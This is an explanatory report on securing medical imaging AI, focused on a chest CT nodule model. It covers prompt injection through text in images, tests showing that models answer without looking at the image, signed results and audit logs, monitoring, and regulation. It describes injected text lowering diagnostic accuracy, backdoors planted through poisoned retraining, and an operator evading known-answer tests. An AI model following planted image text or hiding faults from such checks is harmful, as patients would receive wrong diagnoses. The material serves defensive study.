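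The best evidence of progress comes from surgical video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) compared two generations of the same model family. Misleading text shown throughout the clip reduced accuracy from 74% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model's output sometimes included a warning that the on-screen text didn't match the video, but a 30-point drop would still be unacceptable in a hospital.

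Injection can happen without an attacker. A study reported in heise online's *AI in medicine* found that ordinary handwritten labels and watermarks on tissue images influenced the answers of three commercial models.

### Removing text from images and metadata

The obvious defence is to remove all text before the model receives the image. The chest CT would lose little, because CT slices normally contain no text. The viewer draws the patient's name and the orientation letters over the image from the metadata. Software could hold back any slice with text in its pixels and pass on only the coded metadata that the model needs, such as slice spacing and orientation. The model would then lose free-text notes, including useful ones such as "after surgery".

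Some images contain text that is needed to interpret them. An X-ray usually has a letter burned into the pixels marking the left or right side, and ultrasound images often include measurements. If software deletes the side marker, the model may report a collapsed lung on the wrong side, particularly in the rare patient whose heart is on the right.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026), a paper on body-worn cameras, proposes a more selective filter. The filter finds each piece of text, scores how likely it is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs only the suspicious ones, though aggressive settings also remove useful information. In medicine, it would probably miss a false measurement, which looks the same as a true one.

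A simpler check is to run a detector that flags any text in the image. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) found in *Coupled or Independent* that such a detector caught 83% of skin photographs with planted text, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Skin photographs rarely contain writing, but X-rays have side markers, so the same detector would presumably flag nearly every X-ray.

Checking a scanner's digital signature would reveal text that someone added to the pixels after signing, but it might miss text planted in the patient name field, because the signature may not cover that field.

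### Separating instructions from data

A hospital can instead leave the text in place and tell the model not to obey it. Akbasli's team added protective instructions, which reduced the median success rate of the invisible text only from 57% to 44%. Clusmann and colleagues told their models to behave ethically, which reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not protect the other three models.

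A stricter version extracts the text from the image and gives it to the model separately, marked as untrusted data. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found that this reduced attack success to 21%, 6% and 5% on three models, but did not test attackers who adapted to the defence. The "untrusted" label is also a problem in medicine because the model still has to rely on the side marker. If the model ignores all text in the image, it loses the same information as if software had erased the text.

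### Fixed output formats

A fixed format makes the model choose from listed values instead of writing freely. This can keep a planted sentence out of the report and prevent the model from sending unexpected commands to other software, but it can't stop the model from choosing the wrong value. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* required answers in nine fixed fields, and the attack changed "malignant" to "benign" or the reverse and left most of the other fields unchanged.

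Fixed formats also make it harder to report anything unusual. The format in the same study had fields for the patient's age and family history, which can't be determined from a picture of a mole, but no field for "unknown". A format for chest CT should include an option for images the model can't assess and space for findings that weren't requested.

### A second model as a cross-check

Clusmann and colleagues also used a second copy of each model to look for malicious content and correct the first copy's answer. This check failed for Claude 3, GPT-4o and Reka Core, which is unsurprising because the second copy read the same planted text.

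Paul and colleagues studied this weakness in more detail, using a system that classified skin photographs as cancer or not cancer in two ways. One part found similar images in a reference collection and took the majority diagnosis, while a vision-language model gave its own answer after seeing those results. Comparing the two answers reveals an error only if they differ. With only two possible diagnoses, two wrong answers are always the same, so the comparison can't detect cases where both parts are wrong.

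How often both parts failed together depended on the order of two routine steps, cropping the photograph to the lesion and searching with it. When the software searched with the whole photograph, shrinking it made the planted text too small to read, and both parts were wrong in 43% of the cases with any error. When it cropped first, the text stayed legible and the share rose to 71%, so comparing answers could catch at most 29% of the faulty cases. Without an attack, the two versions were almost equally accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

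A conventional nodule detector should be a better cross-check for the chest CT. It is trained only on marked scans, so it cannot follow written instructions, though text over a nodule could still cause it to miss the nodule. The image search in Paul's experiment lacked this advantage because it used a model trained to match pictures with text. Nobody appears to have tested a nodule detector as a cross-check. In normal use, it would also often disagree with the vision-language model about small nodules, as two nodule models do with each other.

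### High scores without the image

A model can also go wrong without any tampering. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues gave four leading models the questions from six image and video benchmarks but withheld the pictures. They report that the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. In a separate test, models confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time.

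The average hides large differences. On two medical benchmarks, the paper gives enough figures to calculate the accuracy with and without images.

| Model | Microscopy (MicroVQA), with image | Without | Medical exam questions (MedXpertQA-MM), with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 77.8% | 37.9% |

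Without images, Gemini 3 Pro kept less than half of its accuracy on both benchmarks. This contradicts the paper's statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them, unless the figures come from separate runs. Each question has five options, so guessing alone would give about 20% accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues removed the images from the public questions in ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, and trained a small language model on the remaining text. On the held-out test, this model beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written, which would be useless for diagnosing a patient.

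Some benchmarks are harder to answer without the images. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), which uses CT and MRI images, accuracy fell close to chance when the images were removed. Without an image, the medical model MedGemma-4B almost always reported no disease. That default would be dangerous for a patient with a nodule whose scan failed to load.

### Withholding, swapping and masking

Suppose a hospital gives a vision-language model a follow-up CT with a note saying "follow-up of a nodule in the right upper lobe", and asks whether that lobe contains a nodule. The model correctly says yes. To find out whether the answer came from the scan or the note, a tester keeps the text the same and changes only the image.

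| Image the model receives | Correct response | Response of a model that uses only the note |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's CT | Yes | Yes |
| None, or a blank one | Cannot assess | Yes |
| Another patient's CT, with a nodule in that lobe | Yes | Yes |
| Another patient's CT, with no nodule | No | Yes |
| The patient's CT with the nodule masked | No, or cannot assess | Yes |

The fault appears in the fourth row, where the answer hasn't changed even though the nodule is gone. The model has probably taken the answer from the note. An unchanged answer is correct in the third row.

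A single swap isn't proof, because the model might have mistaken a blood vessel in the second scan for a nodule. The tester should repeat the test, for example with 50 scans that contain a nodule in that lobe and 50 that don't, all with the same note. If the model says yes to 46 of the first group and 45 of the second, it detects 92% of the nodules but correctly clears only 10% of the other scans. A useful summary is

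0.92 + 0.10 − 1 = 0.02

where 0 means that the answers don't depend on whether a nodule is present, and 1 is perfect. The tester should use copies on a separate system, so that no swapped scan can reach a patient's record.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested models with such swaps, using chest X-rays and yes-or-no questions. The table shows each model's overall accuracy and how many of its correct answers changed after a swap. The last model, included for comparison, receives only text.

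| Model | Accuracy | Changed when the finding differed | Changed when the finding was the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| MedGemma-27B-text | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small changed some answers, but about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it differed. The three best models clearly used the image, but kept about half of their correct answers when those answers should have changed. The text-only model scored higher than two models that were given the X-rays, although always answering no would have scored 52.0%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

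Withholding the image is easier than swapping it, but the results are harder to interpret. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, replaced mammograms with a blank image, an unrelated photograph or nothing, and let four small open models choose "none of the above". When asked for the standard category of suspicion, Qwen2-VL chose this option 92% of the time without a mammogram, but also 63% of the time with one. InternVL3's rate rose from 14% with mammograms to 91% without them, which is much better evidence that the image mattered. MedGemma-4B assigned a category every time, even without a mammogram.

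Masking tests whether the answer depends on the right part of the image. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area that radiologists had marked, the three best models changed only 18% to 34% of their correct answers. A mask of the same size in a corner changed 3% to 10%. The low figures don't prove that the models ignored the disease, because a conventional image classifier, which had no text to rely on, changed only 6%. Some diseases also leave signs outside the marked area. A small lung nodule usually doesn't, so masking should work better for the chest CT.

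### Why a fluent explanation proves little

A vision-language model can support its answer with a sentence such as "there is a 7 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe". This sounds like an observation, but the model learned to write it from similar sentences in its training text and can produce one without an image. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions that models wrote with and without the image. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* reports that one kind of fine-tuning raised accuracy on medical benchmarks while making the answers depend less on the image, so a higher score doesn't make the descriptions more trustworthy.

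Agreement between a model's explanation and its answer is also a weak check. In the mammography study, the two usually agreed, but for the category of suspicion, both were wrong in 56% to 92% of the cases the researchers could classify. In one example where they disagreed, a model gave the correct category, which calls for further imaging, but its explanation described a normal breast. The models' stated confidence in their answers stayed near 90 to 100 out of 100 even when the mammogram was missing.

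Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't solve the problem. In the surgical study, misleading text also corrupted the intermediate observations about colour and blood flow, so the wrong conclusion appeared to follow from evidence. Under attack, step-by-step reasoning lowered one model's accuracy in detecting bleeding from 50% to 37% but raised another's from 42% to 67%. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, also warn that plausible explanations often fail to reflect how the model reached its decision.

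An explanation is still useful if it makes a claim that someone can check. If the model gives the slice number and position of the nodule, a radiologist can look there in the original scan and use what they see as the evidence. They can't do this if the explanation gives no location, however well written it is.

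## Protecting the result and watching the system in use

When the approved model has analysed the right scan correctly, its result still has to reach the radiologist's report, and a model that works well today may not work as well next year. A hospital therefore has to protect each result on its way to the report and keep checking the system for as long as it is in use.

### How a correct result goes wrong

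Suppose the model correctly finds a 4 mm nodule in the follow-up CT. The inference server sends a structured report and an overlay to the PACS, and a separate message sends the nodule's size to the radiologist's report. Along the way, the result can be delayed too long, changed, attached to the wrong study or replaced by an older version.

*Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* describes an AI tool for fractures whose results appeared in the PACS 8 minutes after the X-rays on average, and sometimes after 23 minutes. If a radiologist already had the X-ray open, the AI's marking didn't appear until they closed and reopened the image. A missing result can look like a scan without findings. The AI Results profile from IHE requires software to state a simple negative finding explicitly, so a hospital that uses the profile can treat a missing result as a fault.

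A result can end up in the wrong study when the software copies the patient's details from the work order that started the analysis rather than from the images. If the work orders do not match the scans, a correct measurement is saved in the next patient's record. Comparing the study identifier in the result with the one in the source images would reveal the error.

When a hospital reruns the model after a repair, the PACS holds both the old and new results for the same scan. Picking the newest result isn't always safe because, as IHE notes, its date shows when software created it, not when the scanner made the images. Today's reanalysis of last year's CT therefore looks newer than yesterday's analysis of the follow-up scan. Another IHE profile offers a way to mark results as superseded, but the AI Results profile doesn't require it.

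### Hospital messages without a check on the sender

Hospitals usually exchange text results as HL7 version 2 messages, which are lines of text divided into fields. HL7, the organisation behind the format, describes version 2.9 as "largely silent" on authentication and confidentiality and leaves both to the sending and receiving programs. If those programs provide neither, someone with access to the connection can send a false measurement or change 4 mm to 14 mm in a genuine message.

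In one experiment, researchers placed a computer between a laboratory machine and a medical records system, intercepted blood and urine results and passed on altered ones, according to Healthcare Innovation's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives*. They used a test network they had built, so the experiment shows that the messages are easy to alter, but not how many hospital networks attackers could get into. In *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging*, Eichelberg, Kämmerer and Kleber (2020) include false HL7 messages among five attack scenarios and say that many of the available defences are not in common use.

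*Cybersecurity challenges for medical imaging* recommends TLS with certificates at both ends, so that each program can verify the other. A message router between two connections can still change the reported size. The reporting software could catch this by fetching the signed structured report from the PACS and comparing the sizes before the radiologist signs. The same comparison is harder with the finished report, which is often free text. IHE is drafting a machine-readable format for the finished report, the *Imaging Diagnostic Report*, but has not yet formally published it.

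### What a verifiable result should contain

To check a result months later, an investigator needs to know which images, software and settings produced it, and whether anyone has changed it since. The table compares these needs with what DICOM structured reports and the IHE profile provide.

| Needed | Provided? |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the source images | Yes for outlined regions, optional for some other findings |
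| Hashes of the source images | A hash or signature reference, but only in signed reports |
| Hash of the array the model received | Not among the required fields |
| Model name and software version | Yes |
| Hash of the model release | Not among the required fields |
| Decision threshold | Optional free text |
| Time of the analysis | Yes |
| Findings and measurements | Yes |
| Signature | Optional |

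IHE also requires a device identifier, which should change whenever the supplier updates the algorithm. This helps with honest updates, but someone who secretly replaces the weights can leave the identifier unchanged. A hash of the signed manifest would be better evidence. DICOM (2026) has an optional text field for an algorithm's parameters, where a supplier could put both the threshold and this hash.

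A result may need more than one version number. In IHE's worked example of a lung-nodule CT, one program assigns the overall risk category, another measures the nodule and a third outlines it, each with its own version. Software could also check results for inconsistent values. The example gives the nodule a long axis of 12.8 mm, a short axis of 9.2 mm and a mean diameter of 11.5 mm, although the average of the two axes is 11.0 mm. The numbers are only illustrative, and the mean could include other measurements, but in a real report the difference would be worth checking.

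DICOM (2026) requires a signed structured report to include a hash or signature reference for every image it lists as evidence. If someone later edits one of those images, it will no longer match the report. The signature must also cover the findings and the study identifier, but DICOM's minimum list doesn't include the patient's details or the section where IHE puts the algorithm's version. If the signature covers only the minimum, someone could change the version there without invalidating it, so the supplier should repeat the version among the findings or sign that section too. DICOM still allows MD5 and SHA-1 for the image hashes, but a hospital should ask for SHA-256 instead.

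The inference server should sign the result as soon as the model finishes, before anyone can alter it on the way to the PACS.

### An audit log that exposes changes

A result can be overwritten or deleted, so the hospital also needs a separate log of every analysis. Each entry should contain the time, the image and array hashes, the manifest hash, the threshold and a hash of the result. It should also list the scores of all candidate nodules, including those below the threshold. IHE strongly recommends, but doesn't require, an audit system that records when and where software distributes and displays results.

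The log should be append-only, so that nobody can change or delete old entries unnoticed. It can use a hash chain like the image log described earlier, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. A toy version could compute each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 3, adding the nodule size in millimetres and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. The table starts from a hash of 10 and shows what happens if someone changes the first size from 4 to 14.

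| Entry | Original size | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 mm | 34 | 44 |
| 2 | 6 mm | 11 | 41 |
| 3 | 5 mm | 38 | 31 |

The change affects every later hash, even though the second and third sizes stayed the same. With a real hash function, an attacker can't find another change that brings the final value back to 38.

An outside service could timestamp the latest hash every night, which would reveal whether an attacker had rewritten the chain or deleted its last few entries. An attacker could still change or delete entries written since the last timestamp without being detected. If the software never logs an analysis, the hashes will still match, so staff should also compare the number of entries with the number of scans the PACS sent to the model.

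### Known-answer tests

A log records what the system did but not whether the model still works. The hospital can check this by rerunning scans for which it already has the approved model's answers and comparing the results.

Suppose someone alters the model so that it errs on 5% of the cases it used to get right. If the hospital picks *n* of those cases at random, the chance that the altered model gets them all right is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 cases this is

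0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

so the test has a 95% chance of showing at least one error. Rarer errors need more cases. If the model errs on 1% of them, the hospital needs 299, and at 0.1% it needs 2,995.

The calculation holds only if the hospital picks the cases at random. If it picks 59 large, obvious nodules and the altered model misses only small ones, the model will pass the test. Repeating the same 59 cases every night can catch a new change, but not a fault that went undetected in those cases the first time. Drawing 59 new cases each night would cut the chance of missing the 5% fault to about 0.2% after two nights.

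The hospital can make the test much more sensitive by comparing scores as well as final answers. Changed weights will usually shift many scores slightly, so a few cases may be enough to detect the change, provided the comparison allows for ordinary rounding differences. The test scans should also go through the whole system, from DICOM file to finished result. A case like the earlier nodule that scored 0.62 would then reveal a threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.7.

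If the test scans don't contain a backdoor's trigger, a model with that backdoor is certain to pass, however many scans the hospital uses. The test scans should look like ordinary examinations so that a dishonest cloud operator can't recognize them and run the approved model only on them.

### Monitoring inputs, outputs and agreement

Known-answer tests use old scans, so they can't show how well the model works with a new scanner or after a change in the hospital's patients. Gradual changes of this kind, and the loss of accuracy they can cause, are called drift. To find drift, a hospital can monitor the model's input scans, its results and how often radiologists agree with those results.

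Monitoring a model's inputs doesn't require diagnoses, so it can work quickly. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) gives an example from Clalit Health Services, which used a model to predict which patients with chronic conditions were likely to need hospital care. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring software detected a shift in the values of one blood test. The shift apparently did little harm because that test had little weight in the model. For chest CTs, the equivalent would be tracking slice thickness, reconstruction kernel, scanner model and patient age.

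For outputs, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that sets limits on normal variation. Suppose the nodule model normally flags 30% of scans and the hospital runs 200 scans a week. The standard deviation of the weekly rate is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

If the hospital sets the alarm at three standard deviations, the weekly rate of flagged scans can vary between about 20% and 40% without triggering it. If a fault makes the model miss a quarter of the scans it should flag, the true rate falls to 22.5%, but the chance of an alarm in any given week is only about 22%. The average wait for an alarm is about four and a half weeks, by which time the model would have missed about 67 scans.

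A change in the output rate doesn't always mean a fault. The fracture tool found fractures in 31.2% of X-rays when the hospital used it only at night and on weekends. After the hospital started using it around the clock, the rate fell to 23.3%, probably because a smaller share of daytime patients had fresh injuries. An alarm based on the old rate would have gone off even if the tool was working correctly.

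Differences between hospitals can also hide a problem at one of them. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated several sites and gave each its own monitoring program. This improved the F1 score for detecting drift by 1.4% to 10.3% compared with monitoring all the results together. When the sites had no reference data of their own, the best method had an F1 score of only 74.3%.

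Agreement with radiologists is closer to what the hospital wants to know. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* describes a short form on which doctors can agree or disagree with a result, correct it and report a poor image. IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) defines a standard way to record which findings someone accepted or rejected, so hospitals can count rejections over time. AIRA doesn't define how to make sure those judgements are correct.

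Getting radiologists to fill in such forms is difficult. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) reports that they often resist checking AI results during their work, and that checking old cases by hand takes too much expert time. Its framework instead uses several language models to extract the diagnosis from the final radiology report and compare it with the AI's answer. *Assess AI Ingest Specification Designed Document v3* (Bialecki, 2024) describes an American College of Radiology registry that also collects AI results together with final reports.

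The final report is only a proxy for the true diagnosis. It may take months, and another CT or a biopsy, to establish whether a small nodule was cancer. If the patient moves to another hospital in the meantime, the first hospital may never learn the result. Because of this delay, a monthly accuracy figure based on confirmed diagnoses can describe a version of the model that the supplier has already replaced.

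Hospitals have published very little on how long monitoring takes to detect real faults. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) note in *State of the AI* that few reports describe practical experience with monitoring. Their team at the Mayo Clinic has put 17 algorithms into use since 2019 but has only recently increased its focus on monitoring them. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* says that hospitals often rely on informal complaints, occasional audits and incident reports, which may not reveal a problem promptly.

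### Is the radiologist a reliable last check?

Every method so far can miss a fault, so hospitals tend to rely on the radiologist to notice a wrong result. Experiments suggest this is risky because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

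| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of their ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done without suggestions, so part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped them. The suggestions were also simulated, and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Radiologists might trust a tool even more if it were rarely wrong.

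*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a much smaller effect in people reading X-rays. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. These readers gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, which may explain part of the difference.

Warning clinicians that an AI system is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays did so despite such a warning. Radiologists can also miss obvious things without AI. In an experiment described in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and about 83% failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

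The radiologist is therefore a useful check, but a hospital should not count on the radiologist to catch whatever the other checks miss. For the follow-up CT, the radiologist should read the scan and note any nodules before opening the AI result. This uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, so a busy department may not keep doing it.

Automation bias also weakens monitoring. If the AI misses a nodule and the radiologist accepts its reading, the final report agrees with the AI and the monitoring software counts the case as a success. Having a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without the AI would avoid this. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes something similar for systems that report normal X-rays without a radiologist, where the AI can no longer be compared with routine reports.

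### What to do when a check fails

A failed check is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that monitoring have a clear owner and "stop rules", which say in advance when to switch a model off. For the follow-up CT, the hospital could respond in this order:

1. **Quarantine the result.** Staff keep it out of the report and mark any copy in the PACS as suspect. They shouldn't delete it, because investigators will need it. If a known-answer test has failed, they stop the model for all patients.
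2. **Recover the image.** If a slice's signature is invalid, staff retrieve the original series from the scanner, which usually keeps recent examinations for a limited time. If the scanner no longer has it, they look for a backup with a valid signature. Another scan is the last resort because it exposes the patient to more radiation.
3. **Read without AI.** A radiologist reads the verified images. The Cleveland Clinic researchers quoted by Health Imaging warn that downtime can affect patients once their care depends on AI, so the department needs enough staff to manage without it.
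4. **Find the other affected patients.** The log shows which scans the faulty system analysed, and radiologists review those where a wrong result could have changed the patient's care.
5. **Test before restarting.** The repaired system has to pass the known-answer test, including new cases that would have revealed this fault.

The fourth step is much easier if the hospital tests often and logs enough detail. At 200 scans a week, a fault affects about 30 scans if a nightly test reliably catches it, or 200 if the test is weekly. If someone had raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, staff could search the log for candidates that scored between those values and call back the right patients without running the model again. A conversion error takes more work because the logged scores are wrong, so the hospital has to rerun the affected scans with the correct software.

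A backdoor is the worst case because earlier known-answer tests can't show when it was introduced, so the hospital has to check cases back to the day it installed the model. If investigators know the trigger, they can search the stored scans for it. Otherwise, radiologists may have to review every scan in which the model found nothing, starting with patients for whom a missed cancer would be most dangerous.

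## What regulators ask manufacturers and hospitals to show

A hospital can verify signatures and rerun test scans itself, but the supplier of the nodule model holds the weights, training records and security test reports. Medical device law determines how much of this evidence the supplier (legally the "manufacturer") must produce and who may see it.

The nodule model is a medical device in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, the exemption doesn't cover software intended to analyse medical images.

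### What US law requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Most diagnostic AI reaches the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has added cybersecurity duties to this and most other routes.

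The section applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Under the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device with a USB port counts as able to connect, even if the manufacturer didn't intend it to go online. A nodule model that never sends data outside the hospital would almost certainly still qualify as a cyber device.

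The manufacturer of a cyber device must give the FDA:

- a plan for finding, fixing and disclosing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale
- evidence of processes that provide "reasonable assurance" of security, including regular patches and faster ones for critical flaws
- a software bill of materials.

The section doesn't mention images or AI models, and "reasonable assurance" leaves the choice of technical measures open. The duties arise only when a manufacturer applies to the FDA, so a CT scanner cleared in 2018 isn't covered until its manufacturer makes a change that needs a new application.

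### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's guidance goes into much more detail but isn't binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law. Ignoring the guidance is still risky. In one FDA example, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a new threat. If the manufacturer couldn't show that the software was safe anyway, the FDA would probably refuse clearance.

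The guidance calls for a threat model, which is an analysis of how someone might attack the device and what would stop them. It recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. This assumption covers both the computer that Mirsky and colleagues hid on a scanner's cable and an attacker who changes a measurement from 4 mm to 14 mm before it reaches the report.

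The FDA also wants devices to authenticate the data they receive and to send data that other systems can authenticate. It treats this as a stronger requirement than integrity alone. For the follow-up CT, the AI server should check where the slices came from, and the PACS should be able to check where the result came from. The guidance doesn't specify a method. TLS with certificates at both ends might well satisfy a reviewer, even though it can't detect edits made in the PACS.

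The guidance also recommends that devices verify that incoming data has not changed "in transit or at rest", which comes closer to recommending signed images. A CT scan is at rest in the archive for years, so only evidence created before it got there could fully meet this recommendation. However, the guidance doesn't mention image signatures, and the manufacturer of a nodule model can't make another company's scanner sign its slices.

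The recommendations for software are more concrete. The device should authenticate its code and configuration before running them, accept only signed updates, and block unauthorised rollbacks to older versions. A nodule product built this way would block such a rollback to last year's release, even if that release had a valid signature, and would detect if someone had raised a threshold in a signed settings file.

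Manufacturers should also submit the results of security tests. These include penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the product. The report on these tests should state how independent the testers were, how long they spent and what they found. The FDA recommends repeating security tests after release, for example once a year.

### Attacks on the model itself

The cybersecurity guidance applies to devices that contain AI, but it doesn't mention data poisoning or adversarial examples. Its list of tests includes "robustness" alongside malformed and unexpected inputs. Such tests send broken files to a program to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. An adversarial CT scan is a valid file, so a product could pass these tests and still miss a nodule in the altered scan.

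Manufacturers can submit less evidence for changes that the FDA lists as unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One example is an algorithm change that doesn't alter the software's structure or connections. This leaves another gap, because a retrained nodule model could fit that description even though poisoned scans can plant a backdoor during retraining. The FDA says only that such changes "could" belong on the list, so a reviewer may still ask for more evidence.

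In January 2025, FDA published a separate draft guidance that deals directly with AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes it as a 67-page text covering the whole life of a product. The draft's cybersecurity section names data poisoning and model evasion (attacks with adversarial examples), but it doesn't set a level of resistance that a model must reach.

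The draft seems not to have been finalized. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its B-list, for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the priorities for the following fiscal year.

Rules for generative AI, such as a vision-language model that drafts reports, are at an even earlier stage. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper for comment in August. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. The discussion paper suggests assessing a model's competence somewhat as medical schools assess trainees, first with benchmarks and then with clinical confirmation. The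 benchmarks would need controls in which the model receives no image, like those in the study by Asadi and colleagues.

### When the approved model is allowed to change

A manufacturer normally needs a new application for a significant change to a device, which would make frequent retraining impractical. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes the intended changes, says how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr. The National Law Review dates the final guidance on these plans for AI to August 2025.

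Suppose the plan for the nodule model allows retraining on scans from new CT machines. Each new version must find at least 90% of the nodules in a fixed test set and make no more than two false marks per scan.

| Version | Nodules found | False marks per scan | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (original) | 90% | 2.0 | Already authorised |
| 1.1 | 91% | 1.8 | Yes |
| 1.2 | 93% | 2.4 | No |

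Version 1.2 finds the most nodules but exceeds the limit on false marks, so the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Approval now covers any version that follows the plan, so a hospital that compares the server's files only with the hash of version 1.0 would wrongly reject version 1.1. The hospital needs a signed manifest for each version, the manufacturer's statement that the plan covers the change, and the supporting test results, although those results would not reveal a backdoor.

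The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, risk management and validation. They must also state the minimum hardware, network properties and security measures that the software needs to run as intended. The regulation doesn't mention attacks specific to AI.

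Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained parts of a model) and adversarial examples. Medical AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software.

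These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. A model on sale before that date is generally subject to the new duties only if the manufacturer significantly changes its design.

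In *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed EU and international rules in force in spring 2025. They found that AI for medical images is subject to much the same rules as other medical AI, and that these rules permit technical measures that vary widely in effectiveness. Even the term "robustness" means different things in different fields. They cite an attack that cut the accuracy of a COVID-19 X-ray model from 96.51% to 10.13% as an example of the danger.

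Parchmann and colleagues conclude that hospitals need stricter, internationally binding rules that take the weaknesses of image models into account. They seem right about the problem, but their solution is less certain. They acknowledge that attacks and defences keep changing, and a law can't require a reliable defence that doesn't exist yet. Detailed technical rules also become outdated, as DICOM's certificate format has. A rule requiring manufacturers to report which attacks they tested and the results would probably last longer than one prescribing a particular defence.

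### The UK position

The UK has no counterpart to Article 15. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives, require manufacturers to validate software and control risks in general terms. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK regulators were still developing frameworks for generative AI in October 2026. (The MHRA is the UK's device regulator.)

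### The seven questions under each regime

The table applies these rules to the seven questions about the chest CT. "From 2028" refers to the AI Act.

| Question | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Right device and patient? | Recommended: authenticate the data source | General security duty | General safety duty |
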